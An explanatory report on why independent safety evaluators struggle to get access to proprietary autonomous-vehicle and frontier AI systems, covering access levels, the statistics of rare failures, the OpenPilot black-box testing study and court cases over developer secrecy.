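# Why independent safety validation struggles to get access to proprietary AI systems

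## What independent safety validation is and what access it needs

Independent safety validation is the testing of a finished system by an organisation that neither develops nor buys it and is not owned by anyone who does. It aims to provide evidence that the system is safe enough in the conditions where people will use it. Consumer products, food and company accounts have long gone through similar outside checks, but autonomous vehicles (AVs), whose software does some or all of the driving, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mostly have not. Private companies own most of these systems and keep much of how they work secret, so an outside tester depends on the developer for the system, data about it, or both.

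Validation is broader than verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Validation has to find problems that the specification doesn't cover. For example, a car can meet every requirement in its specification and still drive badly in fog, because none of the requirements mentioned fog.

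### Who does the testing

Developers do most testing themselves. Their engineers can run the system all day, inspect any component and read years of failure records. But they work for a company that wants to ship, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Customers also run tests. A haulage firm choosing a self-driving truck, or a hospital choosing a language model, tests whether the product suits its own routes or patients. Customers usually test the product as sold and don't have to report the results publicly.

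A third-party evaluator has no product to sell and no purchase to justify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this lack of conflicts of interest gives outside results their legitimacy, and that it matters as early as the choice of which risks to test for. Readers have reason to doubt a developer's own safety claims and can more easily believe an outsider's, but the outsider usually has to base its claims on less knowledge of the system than the developer has.

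Independence in this sense concerns only ownership and role, so an evaluator can count as independent even if the developer pays it or it relies on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for levels of access, black-box, grey-box and white-box, come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) applied these terms to AI audits and added a fourth, outside-the-box access. In the table, a neural network's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the values it computes while it runs.

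| Kind of access | What the evaluator has | Example in driving | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing else | Running the driving software in a simulator and recording what the car does | Sending prompts and reading the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internals, or a version with fewer safeguards | Seeing which objects the software detected and what path it planned | Seeing the model's reasoning trace, or the probability it gave to each possible next word |
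| White-box | The internals themselves: weights, activations or source code | Computing, from the weights of the network that recognises pedestrians, which small change to an image would make it miss one | Reading activations while the model answers, or training it further to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the system: training data, internal test results, incident records, staff | Reading the fleet's mileage and crash logs and interviewing its test drivers | Searching the training data for the questions in a safety test |

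White-box access includes grey-box access, which in turn includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, because an evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still not know what the developer trained it on or what the developer's own tests had found.

Casper and colleagues list which tests each kind of access permits. Black-box access is enough for fixed sets of test questions and for attacks that people write by hand. With output probabilities, an evaluator can steer an automated search for inputs that break the safeguards. More powerful searches need white-box access because they use gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift the output. Fine-tuning, the further training mentioned in the table, also needs white-box access. Several of the paper's authors work at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would gain from wider access, so their general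 case for it deserves some caution. The list itself mostly reflects technical limits, such as the fact that nobody can compute exact gradients from prompts and answers alone.

Black-box testing also has advantages. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019), which used it on the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, gives two reasons for treating a vehicle's software as a sealed unit. Test equipment inserted between components can change how the whole system fails, and a manufacturer is more likely to cooperate with a tester who learns nothing about its design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. It also observes that, resources aside, every stronger form of access brings an auditor closer to being able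 to rebuild the system, which is an obvious problem for the developer.

The labels are less settled than the table suggests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says black-box evaluators may sometimes see reasoning traces, which Brundage and colleagues class as grey-box access. It also counts access to models stripped of their refusals as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues class it as outside-the-box. The two groups classify source code differently too. Two published evaluations can therefore both use the label "black-box" for quite different arrangements, so a list of what the evaluator had access to is more useful than the label.

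Access also includes time, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate dimension. AISI estimates that its automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. Its deepest assessments, in which specialists attack the model by hand and researchers may measure how much it helps human users, can take several weeks. An evaluator with only four days can run the automated tests but not the deepest assessments, even with generous access.

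### Why safety claims need so much data

Serious failures are rare in any system that a company would consider releasing, and it takes a great many trials to show that a rare failure is rare enough. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the usual convention is to rule out any value of p so high that the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest value of p that survives is the solution of

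(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so after 300 such trials the rate could still be about 1 in 100. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave this rule for n above 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far.

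In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did this calculation for self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a trial and used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's whole fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

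The benchmark has hardly changed. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports a fatality rate of 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths during testing. By the same reasoning, one death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it was real. It would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Less serious events require far fewer miles because they happen more often. The requirement is 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for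 reported crashes, so a modest test fleet can support a claim about crashes long before it can support one about deaths.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about as many as the RAND figure. Those miles were not failure-free. Waymo's published rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that this is 95% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is strong evidence. But Waymo gathered that evidence over years of carrying passengers, so it wasn't available when the company decided to start carrying them. The software also changed during those years, while the formula assumes that every trial tests the same system.

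Using a driving record to judge safety also assumes that conditions stay the same. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its current cities get no appreciable snow. In November 2026 the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its good record on city streets had not shown whether its cars could handle roadworks on a freeway.

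No outside tester could afford to collect data on this scale, so the developer usually holds the only set. This limited a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers reviewed federal reports of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of them to the police. Those included 89 crashes of Waymo vehicles, 50 of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which was available only for Waymo, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026). Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The institute reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but it could not calculate a rate for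 the other companies.

Language models are cheaper to test, because a prompt costs far less than a mile of test driving, but the same statistical bound applies. Three thousand prompts without a harmful answer leave room for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which could mean 10,000 failures a day for a model that answers ten million requests daily. Charnock and colleagues note that company limits on how fast outsiders may send prompts can keep a sample too small to be statistically useful. More seriously, the bound describes prompts drawn from ordinary use. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime will keep rewording the request until something works, and a low average failure rate is a poor guide to how long that would take. This is one reason evaluators of language models ask for grey-box and white-box access rather than just more prompts.

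### The organisations that do the work

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers and third-party testers would need methods other than driving. Three kinds of firms offer such methods, and each kind needs quite different things from a developer.

**Sellers of simulation and test software** replace road miles with simulated ones. Applied Intuition is the best-known example, and Trustworthy AI, where Norden and colleagues worked, was a smaller one. To test a vehicle's software themselves, these firms need a copy that runs in their simulator, which amounts to black-box access. In *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards* (2018), Applied Intuition's head of policy, Matthew Colford, proposed official tests of this type. Regulators would begin with the 100 most common driving situations, such as merging into freeway traffic, and developers would keep their own training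 scenarios private. The proposal would have helped Applied Intuition's business, and it was also a sensible place to start. However, when a developer licenses a simulator and runs the tests itself, the seller is only a supplier and the testing is not independent.

**Assessors of safety cases** work mostly by reading documents and asking questions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo relies on one to decide whether software is ready for release, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards. Assessors look for gaps in the argument and for claims that the evidence does not support. Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company founded by the engineers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, built its business on this kind of work. Assessors need the full document, the test results behind it and time with the engineers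 who wrote it, nearly all of which is outside-the-box access. A public summary is not enough, because the weak points tend to be in the details it leaves out.

**Accredited inspection bodies** check a product or a company's procedures against a written standard or regulation. Accreditation means that a separate authority has examined the inspector's competence and impartiality. TÜV SÜD and DEKRA, two large German inspection bodies, have long histories in car inspection. Inspection bodies need design documents, safety records, visits to the developer's sites and, for physical tests, vehicles. They also need a standard to inspect against, which no developer can supply on its own.

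Frontier AI has a smaller and younger group of evaluators, with probably a few hundred full-time staff in total by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do similar testing for their governments. All six work largely within whatever access developers agree to give. None of this work yet certifies that a system is safe. AISI has described the science as too young for that, and offers its evaluations as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

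## What an outside tester can measure without the developer's help

With a working copy of a vehicle's driving software, an outsider can find dangerous failures efficiently without learning anything about its design. Estimating how often those failures would happen on real roads is much harder. A December 2019 study by Norden and colleagues illustrates both points. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, in what they called the first independent evaluation of a full-stack commercial autonomous vehicle system. "Full-stack" means that they tested the whole chain of software, from camera images to driving decisions, as one unit. The three researchers had no connection with Comma AI. Waymo later bought their company, Trustworthy AI.

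OpenPilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, which means it steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. In 2019 it ran on more than 4,500 cars and had driven over 10 million miles. Comma AI publishes the source code, so outside testers don't have to ask for a copy.

### Keeping the design confidential

The authors treated OpenPilot as a black box even though they could read its code, because they wanted a method that would also suit companies with secrets to protect. The tester proposes a traffic situation, the simulator runs it, and the tester gets back a single score for how dangerous the run was. The tester's search algorithm receives no information about what the software detected or decided, and it can work without a description of what the simulation settings represent. Returning several scores per run would give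 a fuller picture of the risk, but the authors acknowledged that it would also leak more about the design.

Setting up the test required much more access than running it. OpenPilot ran on a dashboard device with a specialised processor, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had compiled most of it for an ordinary computer. They wrote a modified version, TestPilot, with a fake camera driver that fed in simulated images and a clock that followed the simulator's time. They also forced the control programs to run in a fixed order to make the experiments more repeatable. An outsider could hardly have made these changes to closed software, and would have had to ask the developer for a copy that already ran in a simulator.

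### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

The method starts from a model of ordinary traffic, a probability distribution called P₀. Each draw from P₀, written X, sets the weather, the starting position and speed of every vehicle, and the driving style of the other cars. In the OpenPilot study, X consisted of 426 numbers, 404 of which were settings of a neural network that drove the other cars after training on recordings of human drivers.

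A safety score, f(X), measures how close the car came to a crash when the situation played out. The authors used the shortest time-to-collision. At each instant of a run, they calculated how long the car would take to touch another vehicle if both held their current speed and direction, and f(X) is the smallest value that occurred. Low scores are therefore dangerous. A run counts as a failure if its score falls below a threshold γ, which they set at 0.1 seconds, so failures include extremely near misses as well as crashes. The tester wants to know

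p = P₀(f(X) < γ)

which is the probability that a situation drawn from ordinary traffic ends in failure.

The obvious approach is to draw N situations at random, run them all and count the failures. Statisticians call this naive Monte Carlo. On average there will be Np failures, and the count typically varies by about √(Np(1 − p)) from one batch to the next. Dividing the variation by the average gives the relative error, ε, and solving for N gives

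N ≈ (1 − p) / (pε²)

Suppose the true probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 and the tester wants an estimate that is typically within 10% of it. Then p = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.1, so N is 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.01), or about a million runs. These would contain about 100 failures, a count that typically varies by about 10. Nearly all the computing time would go into runs without a failure.

Smaller batches can be badly misleading. With the same p, a tester who does 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and may conclude that there are none. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that such underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

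Norden and colleagues instead used adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches the rare event in stages. Few runs get below 0.1 seconds, but many might get below 4 seconds, and of those a good share might get below 3. Multiplying these ordinary probabilities together gives the rare one. A version that keeps half the samples at each level works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 situations from P₀, run them and rank them by score.
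2. Make the median score the first level. Half the runs fall below it, so the running estimate is 1/2.
3. Discard the 500 safest situations and replace them with copies of the more dangerous 500.
4. Change each copy slightly, for instance by moving a car back a few metres or making the rain heavier, and run it again. A statistical rule (Markov chain Monte Carlo) determines which changes to keep, so that the set remains a fair sample of ordinary traffic below the current level.
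5. Find the new median, multiply the estimate by another 1/2, and repeat until the level reaches γ.

After 13 halvings the estimate is 1/8,192, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If p is 10⁻⁴, about 82% of the samples at that point score below γ, so multiplying by 0.82 at the fourteenth and last level brings the estimate to 10⁻⁴.

The method saves runs because each of the 14 factors is easy to estimate. If the samples at every level were independent, about 1,300 per level would give the same 10% error, and the whole chain would take roughly 10,000 runs instead of a million. In practice the saving is smaller, because the altered copies resemble their originals and need several rounds of changes. The method may also never find a type of failure that none of the original situations came near.

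Splitting produces a collection of failures but no quick way to generate more. A normalizing flow trained on that collection provides one. This neural network turns random numbers into new situations and gives the exact probability of producing each one. Because it produces failures far more often than ordinary traffic would, each failure has to count for less. If the network generates a situation 1,000 times as often as P₀ does, a failure in that situation adds only 1/1,000 to the count. This reweighting, called importance sampling, keeps the estimate of p correct on average.

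O'Kelly and Sinha had already tried a simpler version with colleagues in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), which tested two research driving programs on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They searched for failures with the cross-entropy method, which assumes a mathematical form for the distribution of dangerous situations and adjusts its parameters step by step. The resulting sampler tended to box in the test car and make the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. Splitting doesn't assume any particular form, which helps when failures have several unrelated causes.

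### What the OpenPilot tests found

The tests took place on about a kilometre of highway in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. OpenPilot drove one car, the traffic model drove five others, and each run lasted at most ten seconds. About 1 run in 10,000 ended in failure. At an average speed of 20 metres per second, 10,000 ten-second runs cover 2,000 kilometres, or 1,243 miles. The paper reports this rate as 1 failure per 1,250 miles.

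Splitting alone cut the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of 10, compared with the same number of random runs. The learned sampler cut it by a factor of about 100, so random sampling would have needed about 100 times as many runs for the same precision. Splitting helped only with rare events, and random sampling did better for anything that happened in more than about 1 run in 1,000.

The method was checked against roughly 160,000 random runs, which were treated as the true answer. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so that answer could itself easily be off by a quarter.

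The failures formed four groups, defined by sun or rain and by a small or large difference in the vehicles' speeds. In direct sunlight OpenPilot did not detect the car ahead and ran into the back of it. In heavy rain it got the lane boundaries wrong. Tracing one of the glare crashes through the software showed that the vision system was only partly responsible. Once the sun had blinded the camera, the vision system correctly assigned a large uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but its best estimate of that position shifted well forward. The planning software relied on the best estimate, made too little allowance for the uncertainty, and accelerated into the car. Neither component had failed catastrophically, and testing each one separately would have missed the problem.

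The cause of the crash is probably the study's most useful finding, and black-box testing alone could not have revealed it. The search found the crash from outside, but to find the cause, the researchers had to look at OpenPilot's debugging output, which they could do because the code was open. With only inputs and outputs, they could have told Comma AI that the car sometimes hits other vehicles in bright sun, but the company would have had to work out why.

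### How far to trust the 1-in-1,250 figure

The simulated car lacked some of the real car's safeguards. Most vehicles with OpenPilot also used radar, which sunlight doesn't blind, but CARLA had no radar model at the time. The researchers accepted that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes. They also left out the driver-monitoring system, which switches OpenPilot off when the driver looks away, and the simulation had no driver who could brake. Their figure therefore applies to an unsupervised, camera-only OpenPilot, which was not its intended use.

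The traffic model is a bigger problem. Importance sampling makes the estimate correct on average for P₀, but it can't make P₀ resemble real roads. The authors chose the weather probabilities. By the formulas in their appendix, it rains in about 42% of runs, and the sun is as likely to be just above the horizon as directly overhead. These choices matter a great deal when rain and sunlight cause the failures. The study gives no failure rate for Phoenix or Seattle, where drivers would meet quite different conditions.

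Norden and colleagues acknowledged that an error in P₀ affects the estimated probability, but pointed out that the search still finds dangerous situations efficiently. This seems right, and it makes the study much stronger for finding faults than for measuring risk. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a critique of the field, points to less careful studies that report failure rates with no statistical or other evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

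Developers have the best data for building a more accurate P₀, because their fleets record real traffic every day. Outsiders mostly rely on public datasets, of which the Waymo Open Motion Dataset is the most prominent. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared that dataset with footage of driverless taxis they filmed from a helicopter in and around Phoenix. The dataset underrepresented short gaps between vehicles and abrupt braking.

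Part of the reason may be that Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's path using both earlier and later frames. This removes sensor noise but also flattens sudden movements, and Waymo publishes no error figures that would show by how much. The recordings are also 20-second clips from before 2021, while Zhang and colleagues filmed in 2023 in one area, so some of the difference may come from newer driving software or local roads. Even so, close following and hard braking are the behaviors a crash model must represent most accurately, so a tester who builds P₀ from this dataset alone will probably underestimate the risk.

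### Disengagement rates

The only figures Norden and colleagues could find to compare with their result were disengagement rates, which show how often a human safety driver takes over from the software. Waymo had reported one disengagement per 11,000 miles, Cruise one per 5,200, Zoox one per 1,900 and Nuro one per 1,000. Comma AI had claimed one per hour of driving for OpenPilot in 2018. The 10,000 simulated runs add up to about 28 hours, so OpenPilot appears to fail far less often than its users took over. But the two figures measure different things, because most takeovers don't prevent a crash.

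Disengagement rates aren't comparable with each other, because companies did not publish their internal definitions and there was no accepted standard for when a driver should take over from the self-driving system. A cautious driver who takes over near every cyclist will produce a higher rate than a relaxed driver in a worse car. A company can also lower its rate by testing on easier roads.

California, which required these disengagement reports from companies testing on its roads, has now dropped them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced replacement rules in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included precautionary and routine takeovers. The 2025 reports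 covered more than 9 million test miles, but the DMV noted that they excluded simulation. Because companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under deployment permits, as the DMV also noted, the reports could have left out the most mature services.

*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard-braking events among the new measures. A takeover now counts as a system failure only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the software from driving reliably. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for this narrower measure, partly to avoid having to report routine events. It should remove a lot of noise, but the developer is still the first to judge what counts as a malfunction. The OpenPilot glare problem might not qualify, since no component broke down.

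### Black-box testing since 2019

Methods for finding rare failures have improved, and companies now use them. In 2022 Arief and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise dangerous situations and used it to guide the sampling. Random testing needed 43 times as many samples to get within 10% of the true rate. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, trained to produce failures directly at a simulated four-way intersection. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of academic methods with comments from industry practitioners, reports that the practitioners already use techniques such as subset simulation, a close relative of multilevel splitting. Their main reservation was that these methods work poorly when a situation has very many variables.

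Most academic studies have used simplified or open-source driving software, whose failures are easier to find. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two search methods to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, with help from the software's developer, Torc Robotics. The evaluation was not independent, because Torc helped fund the work and employed three of the nine authors.

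In their main test, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while the researchers added errors to the vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Two search methods, adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model, each had 1,000 training runs and then found collisions within another 300. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary by trial and error, caused a collision in 94.6% of its runs but tended to repeat the same pattern. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied and more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked in time, and the researchers classed the other five as planner failures.

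Both methods seek out harmful errors, so neither result is a failure rate for the truck. The 2,000 clean runs put an upper limit of about 1 in 670 on the rate under random errors, by the rule of three, and the study offers no closer estimate. Warner and colleagues assumed the errors were as large as a safety specification would allow instead of measuring real sensors, and they did not explore how well the simulation matches the road. Even with the developer as a partner, they did not establish how often the failures they found would occur in traffic.

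Practitioners surveyed for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) also named how closely simulation matches the road as a primary concern, and nearly 30% stressed the lack of dynamic simulation. Most still rely on simulation before going on the road, because physical tests are expensive and complicated.

Newer simulators produce more realistic images by rebuilding real streets from recordings and rendering what a car's cameras would see from wherever it drives. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version of OpenPilot in several of these simulators. In one of them, AlpaSim, OpenPilot scored zero in 247 of 433 scenes, and in just over half of those the car left the road or its route. These scores are weak evidence about its safety in ordinary use, because the test required it to follow a route, and OpenPilot cannot turn at intersections and has no route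 input. After Gao and colleagues added a route input and retrained a small part of the model, the number of zero scores fell to about 35. The other vehicles in their AlpaSim tests replayed recorded movements and could not react to the tested car. CARLA's images were cruder in 2019, but the other cars in the original OpenPilot study could respond to the car under test.

A group led from the University of Michigan has gone furthest towards a standard outside test. The group's paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that no systematic third-party testing programme for autonomous vehicles exists yet and that the details of companies' own tests are largely inaccessible. It proposes two black-box tests. The first resembles a driving exam, with set manoeuvres at several levels of difficulty. The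 second places the software in simulated traffic, where the most dangerous nearby vehicle misbehaves more often than real drivers do, then reweights the crashes to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system, meaning one designed to drive without human supervision under set conditions. Autoware passed 6 of 14 manoeuvres. In simulated traffic, it crashed about every 330 miles, compared with about every 330,000 miles for an average human driver. The tests also exposed a bug that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after the testers reported it.

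However, the crash rate excludes errors of perception, which played a large part in OpenPilot's failures. To simplify the work, the testers gave Autoware the true position of every object around it. The group had also adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match real crash statistics, so the close match between the crash rates of the simulated traffic and real traffic in Michigan is weaker support than it sounds.

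Researchers in this field often use OpenPilot and Autoware because anyone can download them. Liu and colleagues could do much less with a closed commercial system. They took a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software to a test track, fitted it with a GPS receiver and used no data from the car's own systems. Robotic platforms moved a dummy car across the Tesla's path in one scenario and a dummy child in the other. The Tesla passed all ten tests, five of each type, at a normal driving speed of about 20 miles per hour.

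Ten passes are very weak evidence of safety. Even if the tests were independent, a car with a 25% chance of failing each one would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The group presented the exercise only as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car. Outsiders can test a Tesla because the company sells its cars to the public, much as they can test a public chatbot by sending it prompts. Driverless taxi companies keep their vehicles, so an outsider who wants to run even ten track tests has to ask the operator.

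## Why developers withhold data from outside evaluators

Companies can usually refuse to let outsiders test their driverless taxis or unreleased AI models, or read their safety records. They worry about trade secrets, lawsuits, theft, delay, bad publicity and leaks to competitors. How strong these reasons are depends largely on who would receive the data. Competitors can read anything a company publishes, but an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can study the same records without passing them on. The court cases about driverless vehicles concern publication, where the developers' arguments are strongest.

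### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and a company can't make it secret again once they do. Even records that look harmless can help a competitor. For example, a list of the situations in which a driverless car needs a person's help shows which problems its developer hasn't solved.

In January 2022, Waymo sued to keep records of this kind from being released. It had applied to the California DMV in early 2021 for a permit to deploy its cars. The application and Waymo's answers to follow-up questions covered how the cars carry out basic parts of driving, how they interact with support staff, and some of the company's internal processes. In October 2021, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the file under the state's public records law. Waymo blacked out parts of it, and the version the DMV sent out concealed even some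 of the agency's own questions, according to Techwire. The unidentified requester objected, and the DMV said it would release everything unless a court stopped it.

On 22 February 2022 the Sacramento County Superior Court granted Waymo a preliminary injunction, which kept the disputed material secret while the case was pending. The material included Waymo's emergency protocols, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*. California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice. The judge found no evidence of either and thought Waymo very likely to win, according to the ruling in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022).

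However, the DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared in court. The Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) reports that the requester's absence seemed to be a key factor. Nobody argued before the judge that the public needed the records to assess safety, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would rule in a contested case.

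The DMV had the whole file throughout the dispute. Waymo objected only to its publication, which would not justify withholding it from an evaluator who had promised to keep it secret. The case suggests that secrets can be safer with a private evaluator than with a public agency, because public records laws generally don't apply to private firms.

A frontier AI developer can lose a lot from a single leak, because a model's weights are files that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, also warns of "capability reconstruction". This means learning enough about a developer's training methods and data to build a similar model.

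Even a model's answers have some value to competitors, who can use large numbers of them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. But the allegation concerned OpenAI's customer interface, so refusing evaluators black-box access to a released model protects very little. The trade-secret argument justifies strict conditions on who can see weights and training methods, and where, but it is much weaker for safety test results.

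### Legal and regulatory exposure

Records a company gives to an outsider can later become evidence in a lawsuit or investigation. If an evaluator reports that a car sometimes misses pedestrians in fog, the report is also proof that the company knew about the problem. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to advise saying as little as possible. But Cruise, a driverless taxi company majority-owned by General Motors, badly damaged itself by saying too little.

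On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, including some of those who briefed officials that day. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Staff planned to play a 45-second video of the dragging in the meetings and wait for questions. They did not mention the dragging themselves, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing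 it clearly.

Quinn Emanuel, a firm hired by Cruise and GM, concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging through the video. That finding is rather charitable. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and it could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

Cruise's written report is harder to excuse. The report it sent NHTSA the day after the crash left out the dragging, although it had to cover events before, during and after the collision. NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise did not correct the omission, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

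Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise carried out a compliance programme. NHTSA had separately fined the company $1.5 million, according to radio station KSFO.

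The business consequences were much larger. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of concealing the dragging. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees. The crash would have caused Cruise trouble anyway, but the incomplete disclosure made the trouble much worse.

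In this investigation, Cruise was willing to open its files to outsiders who owed it confidentiality and were not there to judge its technology. Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM under attorney-client privilege, had unlimited access to Cruise's employees and documents, and reviewed more than 205,000 of those documents. It did not review the safety of the cars. Few independent safety evaluators get similar access.

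### Tesla's crash reports

Tesla gives commercial reasons for its secrecy, but the records it withholds would also matter most in a lawsuit. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has filed about 85% of these reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, though its cars probably also drive the most miles with such systems on.

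Tesla has NHTSA withhold three items from virtually every crash report: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was one the system was approved for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. An evaluator would need the software version to see whether an update made the cars safer or more dangerous. Tesla has argued in court that competitors could use it to make the same assessment, as Engadget reported in *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

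The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the records, and on 25 March 2026 a federal judge ruled mostly in Tesla's favour. NHTSA may withhold Tesla's crash descriptions and software versions, according to a summary in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The judge was not convinced that releasing the third item, on approved roads, would cause foreseeable harm, and found that NHTSA had not justified withholding other manufacturers' data. It counted in Tesla's favour that NHTSA had routinely granted its confidentiality requests, so the company could reasonably expect the agency to keep doing so.

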